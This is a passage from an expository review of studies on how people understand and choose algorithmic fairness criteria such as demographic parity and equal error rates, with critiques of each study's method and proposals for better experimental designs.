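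In the second survey, 349 people each read one of four hiring rules: demographic parity, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or equalized odds. The researchers dropped questions that correlated poorly with the rest, which left four to eight for each rule. On average, people answered 53% of the remaining questions correctly. Most of the original questions had two possible answers, so someone who guessed every answer might have scored 40% to 50%.

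After adjusting for education, participants scored about 11 percentage points lower on equal false negative rates than on demographic parity. In hiring, a false negative is a qualified applicant who gets no offer, and several participants wrote that they didn't see why an employer would turn down qualified people at all.

People who felt more confident in their understanding scored higher in the first survey, but not in the second. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people said they had relied on their own ideas of fairness, either alone or mixed with the rule, and they scored much lower than those who said they had applied only the rule. Answers to a survey about demographic parity may therefore partly reflect people's own ideas of fairness rather than their opinions of demographic parity.

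People who understood demographic parity better liked it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 on the comprehension questions, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed. Perhaps the rule appeals to people until they see that it can mean passing over a better-qualified applicant. But in the larger survey the correlation between understanding and agreement was only −0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in agreement. Neither survey varied how well people understood the rule, so education could explain the link, or critics might have read more carefully. To find out whether understanding itself reduces support, researchers would have to give a fuller explanation to randomly chosen participants.

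### The effect of the display

Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, recruited 80 online workers in the United States and analysed the answers of 75. Participants decided whether an algorithm should use facts such as age or number of prior convictions to predict reoffending or loan default. Some saw the data as scatterplots and others as short written summaries. The experiment therefore did not test which group rates people think should be equal.

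The format affected people's decisions, but not always in the same direction. In the published estimates for the loan scenario, the odds of letting the algorithm use the size of the loan were about twice as high with text as with a scatterplot. For the applicant's age, the odds were less than half as high with text. Van Berkel and colleagues describe this as a change in perceived fairness, although they analyzed the yes-or-no decisions. Participants also rated fairness from 0% to 100%, and these ratings closely matched their decisions, averaging 77% for facts they included and 25% for facts they excluded.

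The researchers also varied whether participants saw which people had gone on to reoffend or default. Seeing the outcomes made participants less willing to include a fact when predicting reoffending, but made no difference for loans. Someone can reasonably change her mind after learning how defendants behaved, because that is new information, but a change that depends only on whether the data appear as dots or words is harder to justify. That change may partly reflect trouble understanding the data, since participants were least confident when they saw scatterplots split by outcome, and some said they could barely read them.

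The choice of unit may also matter. Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar suggest that employees may judge equivalent allocations as more or less fair depending on whether the unit is hours or dollars. Exley and Kessler's participants similarly equalised whichever type of token they were handling.

### When a difference in accuracy seems justified

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) changed what participants knew about the groups. In an online survey, 85 people considered a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In each of 28 questions, they rated the fairness of three candidate models from 1 to 7. Most questions also gave the accuracy of two earlier models, each trained on only one of the groups. When those models were right 88% of the time for Race A and 78% for Race B, the candidates were as follows.

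| Candidate model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Difference preserved | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated both candidates with equal accuracy higher than the one with a difference. When they had no information about separate models, they rated equality at the higher level as the fairest. But when the separate models differed by ten points, the candidate that preserved the difference had the highest average rating. Its lead was statistically significant over equality at the average but weaker over equality at the higher level, with p-values below 0.1 in three of four cases.

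Even a tie with equality at the higher level would be surprising, because that option is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Participants therefore can't have been objecting that equality would harm someone. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' accuracy as a reference point and judged each candidate by how far it departed from that point. Some participants may also have doubted that a fair process could produce such an improvement for only one group.

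The survey also varied how much training data the hospital had for each group. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, participants rated the preserved difference significantly above the alternatives in three of four comparisons. When Race A had both more data and higher accuracy, the ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers infer that people accept a gap more readily if a shortage of data can't explain it. That distinction would be sensible, because a hospital can collect more data but can't make a disease easier to detect. However, a significant result in only one condition doesn't establish that the two conditions differ.

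Tong and colleagues wanted to study how people respond to differences in base rates, but used differences in accuracy instead because accuracy is easier to explain. Accuracy and base rates are not interchangeable. If 5% of Race A and 15% of Race B have cancer, a useless model that never predicts cancer is 95% accurate for Race A and 85% accurate for Race B. Some of the questions used these accuracy figures, but participants were not told how common cancer was in each group or whether the mistakes were missed cancers or false alarms. The results therefore concern accuracy parity, and people might react differently to a gap in false negative rates.

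The sample was also unusual, because the researchers recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 85 participants, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the scale's midpoint. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 109, mostly for careless answers. Still, the same 85 people answered every question, so the change in average ratings can't be due to different people seeing different information. On the whole, participants who favoured equal accuracy in one question did not treat it as a requirement in the next.

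### Learning the criteria before choosing

Surveys like these take minutes, but in longer studies researchers have taught people several criteria and then let them choose. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people without a background in AI an hour each with an interactive tool. The tool explained eight criteria using a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Participants ranked their top three criteria and later met in teams to agree on a choice.

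Nobody put demographic parity first. The favourites were criteria that compare similar people:

- conditional statistical parity, the first choice of seven people, which requires equal rates of good ratings among people who are alike in relevant respects, such as employment or savings;
- counterfactual fairness, chosen by six, which requires that a person's rating stay the same if only their age, gender or foreign worker status is changed;
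- consistency, chosen by five, which requires similar people to get the same rating.

Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally, so these counts include them twice.

If people count as relevantly similar based on their records, the three-priors rule satisfies all three criteria in any population, however unequal the group rates. These preferences therefore resemble the view that fairness is owed to individuals. The tool also showed participants the gaps in group rates, so they did not choose these criteria merely because they had never seen group totals, as they might have if they had judged only individual cases.

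The team discussions tested whether people would change their minds. In one team, every member kept their original first choice after hearing the others explain theirs. Another team narrowed the options by voting, and the third debated them. All three teams settled on a combination of conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, and one added consistency. But each team had to agree unanimously, so the combinations may have been compromises. A private ranking after the discussion would have shown whether anyone had changed their view, but the procedure did not include one.

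Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people more freedom. Over nearly two hours, participants chose which facts about applicants the model should not discriminate on, ranked them by importance, and assigned each a fairness criterion and a maximum acceptable gap. They could also invent their own criteria. The researchers analysed the answers of 26 of the 30 people they recruited.

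Again, nobody chose demographic parity. Twenty of the 26 participants used different criteria for different attributes, so asking for a single favourite would have misrepresented most of them. One participant chose equal false negative rates for foreign worker status and conditional statistical parity for gender. Many participants allowed some unfairness, but they usually set stricter limits than common legal or industry standards.

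At the end, the researchers reminded participants that criteria can conflict and invited them to revise their priorities. Ten did so, mostly by moving a single fact up or down the list. These revisions changed whom participants most wanted to protect rather than replacing one criterion with another. Priorities were therefore fairly stable within a session, although participants may have wanted to appear consistent in front of the researcher.

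By contrast, most participants' responses in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment matched demographic parity, but the experiment did not include information about qualifications or a criterion that compares people with similar qualifications. The later studies included both. They also explained the criteria at length, and the tool in *I think this is fair* described each criterion's strengths and limitations. Those descriptions may have helped people recognise what they already believed, or persuaded them to adopt a new view.

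### Building a criterion

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) reversed the order in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. Their 18 participants, who also considered a model that rates loan applicants, described fairness in their own words before seeing eight existing criteria. They then turned their ideas into measurable rules with the help of software and a researcher, producing 47 criteria.

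| How participants made the criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| Used an existing criterion directly | 15 |
| Combined existing criteria | 8 |
| Devised a new measure of outcomes | 6 |
| Set a rule for how the model may use facts about people | 18 |

Ten of the 18 rules in the last row banned the use of certain facts, such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone. The other eight specified how much weight facts should have, for example by requiring credit history to count most. Three of the six new outcome measures were the false negative rate for everyone, with no comparison between groups. So at least 21 of the 47 criteria (the 18 rules and these three measures) don't require any rate to be equal across groups. The participants who wanted a low false negative rate overall resembled Bansak and Paulson's respondents, who cared more about the level of errors than about the gap between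 groups.

After a session of about 95 minutes, participants scored 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question quiz. This suggests that people without training can learn the concepts if they have enough time and help, although the score is not comparable with those in the shorter surveys because the questions were different.

Participants arrived at a criterion by moving back and forth between the facts in the model, the people who might suffer from bias, and their general ideas about fairness. One participant began by worrying about historical bias against women and ended by requiring both that changing an applicant's gender never change the rating and that men and women receive good ratings equally often.

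Those two requirements conflict in some populations, as do ignoring race and granting bail at equal rates, and someone who wants both must decide which matters more. Luo and colleagues let participants rank their criteria, and 13 did, but participants saw the model's results on those criteria only in the last step. A longer study could show participants where their requirements conflict and ask them to revise them.

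### When guidance changes the menu

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) ran a randomised experiment on guiding people's choice of a fairness criterion. They asked 109 people with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to assess how an agency allocated job coaching to black and white job seekers. Of these, 54 received no guidance and chose directly from four criteria. The other 55 were guided by two questions, and their answers determined the criterion.

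The first question was who benefits from the agency's decision: everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone whose prediction is correct. The second was whether to compare benefits among all job seekers or only among those whom coaching would help find a job. That question introduced the idea of desert, on the grounds that coaching people who won't find work wastes money.

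| Criterion | Rates (white, black) | Chosen without guidance | Chosen with guidance | Expected with guidance if people answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | 77%, 72% | 19 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Demographic parity | 88%, 67% | 14 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Equal false negative rates | 78%, 69% | 17 | 31 | 27.5 |
| Equal shares coached and employed | 69%, 46% | 4 | 10 | 9.2 |

Each rate in the third row is the share of people who received coaching among those who would benefit from it. Making these rates equal also makes false negative rates equal.

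Guidance nearly doubled the number of people choosing equal false negative rates. But three of the six possible pairs of answers led to that criterion, because anyone who compared only the people whom coaching would help arrived there regardless of their first answer. Someone answering both questions at random would choose it half the time, and the guided choices did not differ significantly from what random answers would produce (p = 0.64).

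Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance helps people make more informed choices. Their experiment can't show whether participants thought carefully and disagreed in roughly these proportions, or were indifferent and chose from a menu that favoured one criterion. Repeating the experiment with the same questions but a different mapping from answers to criteria would help, as would showing participants the criterion they had arrived at and asking whether they accepted it. Each participant chose a criterion only once, so the experiment compares two groups of people and does not show anyone changing their mind.

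After choosing a criterion, participants calculated its rates and rated the fairness of the same allocation from 1 to 7. Those who had chosen accuracy parity, where the gap between groups was five percentage points, gave an average rating of 4.2. The averages were 3.4 for equal false negative rates, 3.0 for demographic parity and 2.5 for the last criterion, where the gap was 23 points. The size of the gap they had just calculated may have influenced their ratings, but people who chose different criteria may also have differed in other ways.

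### Created by the method or worked out by the person

One reading of these results is that people have no settled view about group rates and form one during the study from whatever the researcher shows them, whether that is an earlier model's accuracy, a list of four criteria or a pair of questions about desert. Their stated preferences would then be largely a product of the study, and another study would produce different ones.

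On another reading, people begin with incomplete or conflicting convictions, and the task helps them work out a view. The philosopher John Rawls described an ideal version of this process. A person starts with judgments she is confident about and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible on reflection. She also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Rawls called the state in which her judgments and principles fit together reflective equilibrium.

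The woman who approves each decision of the three-priors rule might learn that it wrongly flags harmless people more often in group A, and decide that false positive rates should be equal. She might then learn that this could mean holding a lottery among people with long records in group A, which strikes her as unfair to those who lose. She might abandon the principle, accept the lottery or settle for a smaller gap between the rates. If a researcher asked her only once, the preference they recorded could depend on when they asked, even though she had good reasons for each change.

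A change of answer is therefore compatible with both readings. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what caused the change and whether it lasted. If people are working out a view, their answers should respond to relevant facts, such as why a gap exists or who would be worse off if it were closed, but not to the choice of chart or the number of routes through a menu. Researchers could also let participants judge which information is relevant. For example, they could tell participants that an earlier model's accuracy came from unusable data, then see whether they still preferred candidates with similar accuracy. If they did, the earlier figure would be anchoring their choices without giving them a reason for those choices.

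Researchers could also test whether the starting point matters by randomly assigning half of the participants to begin with verdicts on individual defendants and the other half to begin with group rates. Each half would then see the other's material, learn where their answers conflicted and privately revise whatever they wished. Some weeks later, everyone would choose between new systems in a format neither half had used before. If the method had created their preferences, the two halves would probably still differ, or people's new choices would bear little relation to their revised answers. If people had worked out a view, their starting point should matter less and most should make choices that match their revised answers.

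Without the delay and the new format, the two halves might agree only because both had just seen the same persuasive display. Researchers would also have to compare each person's answers over time, since the overall percentages could stay the same while many people switched sides.

None of the studies described here combined these checks. The studies by Luo and colleagues come closest to Rawls's process because participants explained their reasons and could revise their choices, but the studies had no comparison group that started from a different point and no later retest. Each study also had only 18 to 30 participants, and a researcher was present.

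People's stable views may differ and may not include a group criterion. *I think this is fair* left four people out of its main analysis because they judged the model by whether it used facts relevant to a person's ability to repay, rather than by whom its outcomes favoured. A study that offers only group criteria can't show whether such people would still reject all of those criteria after further thought.
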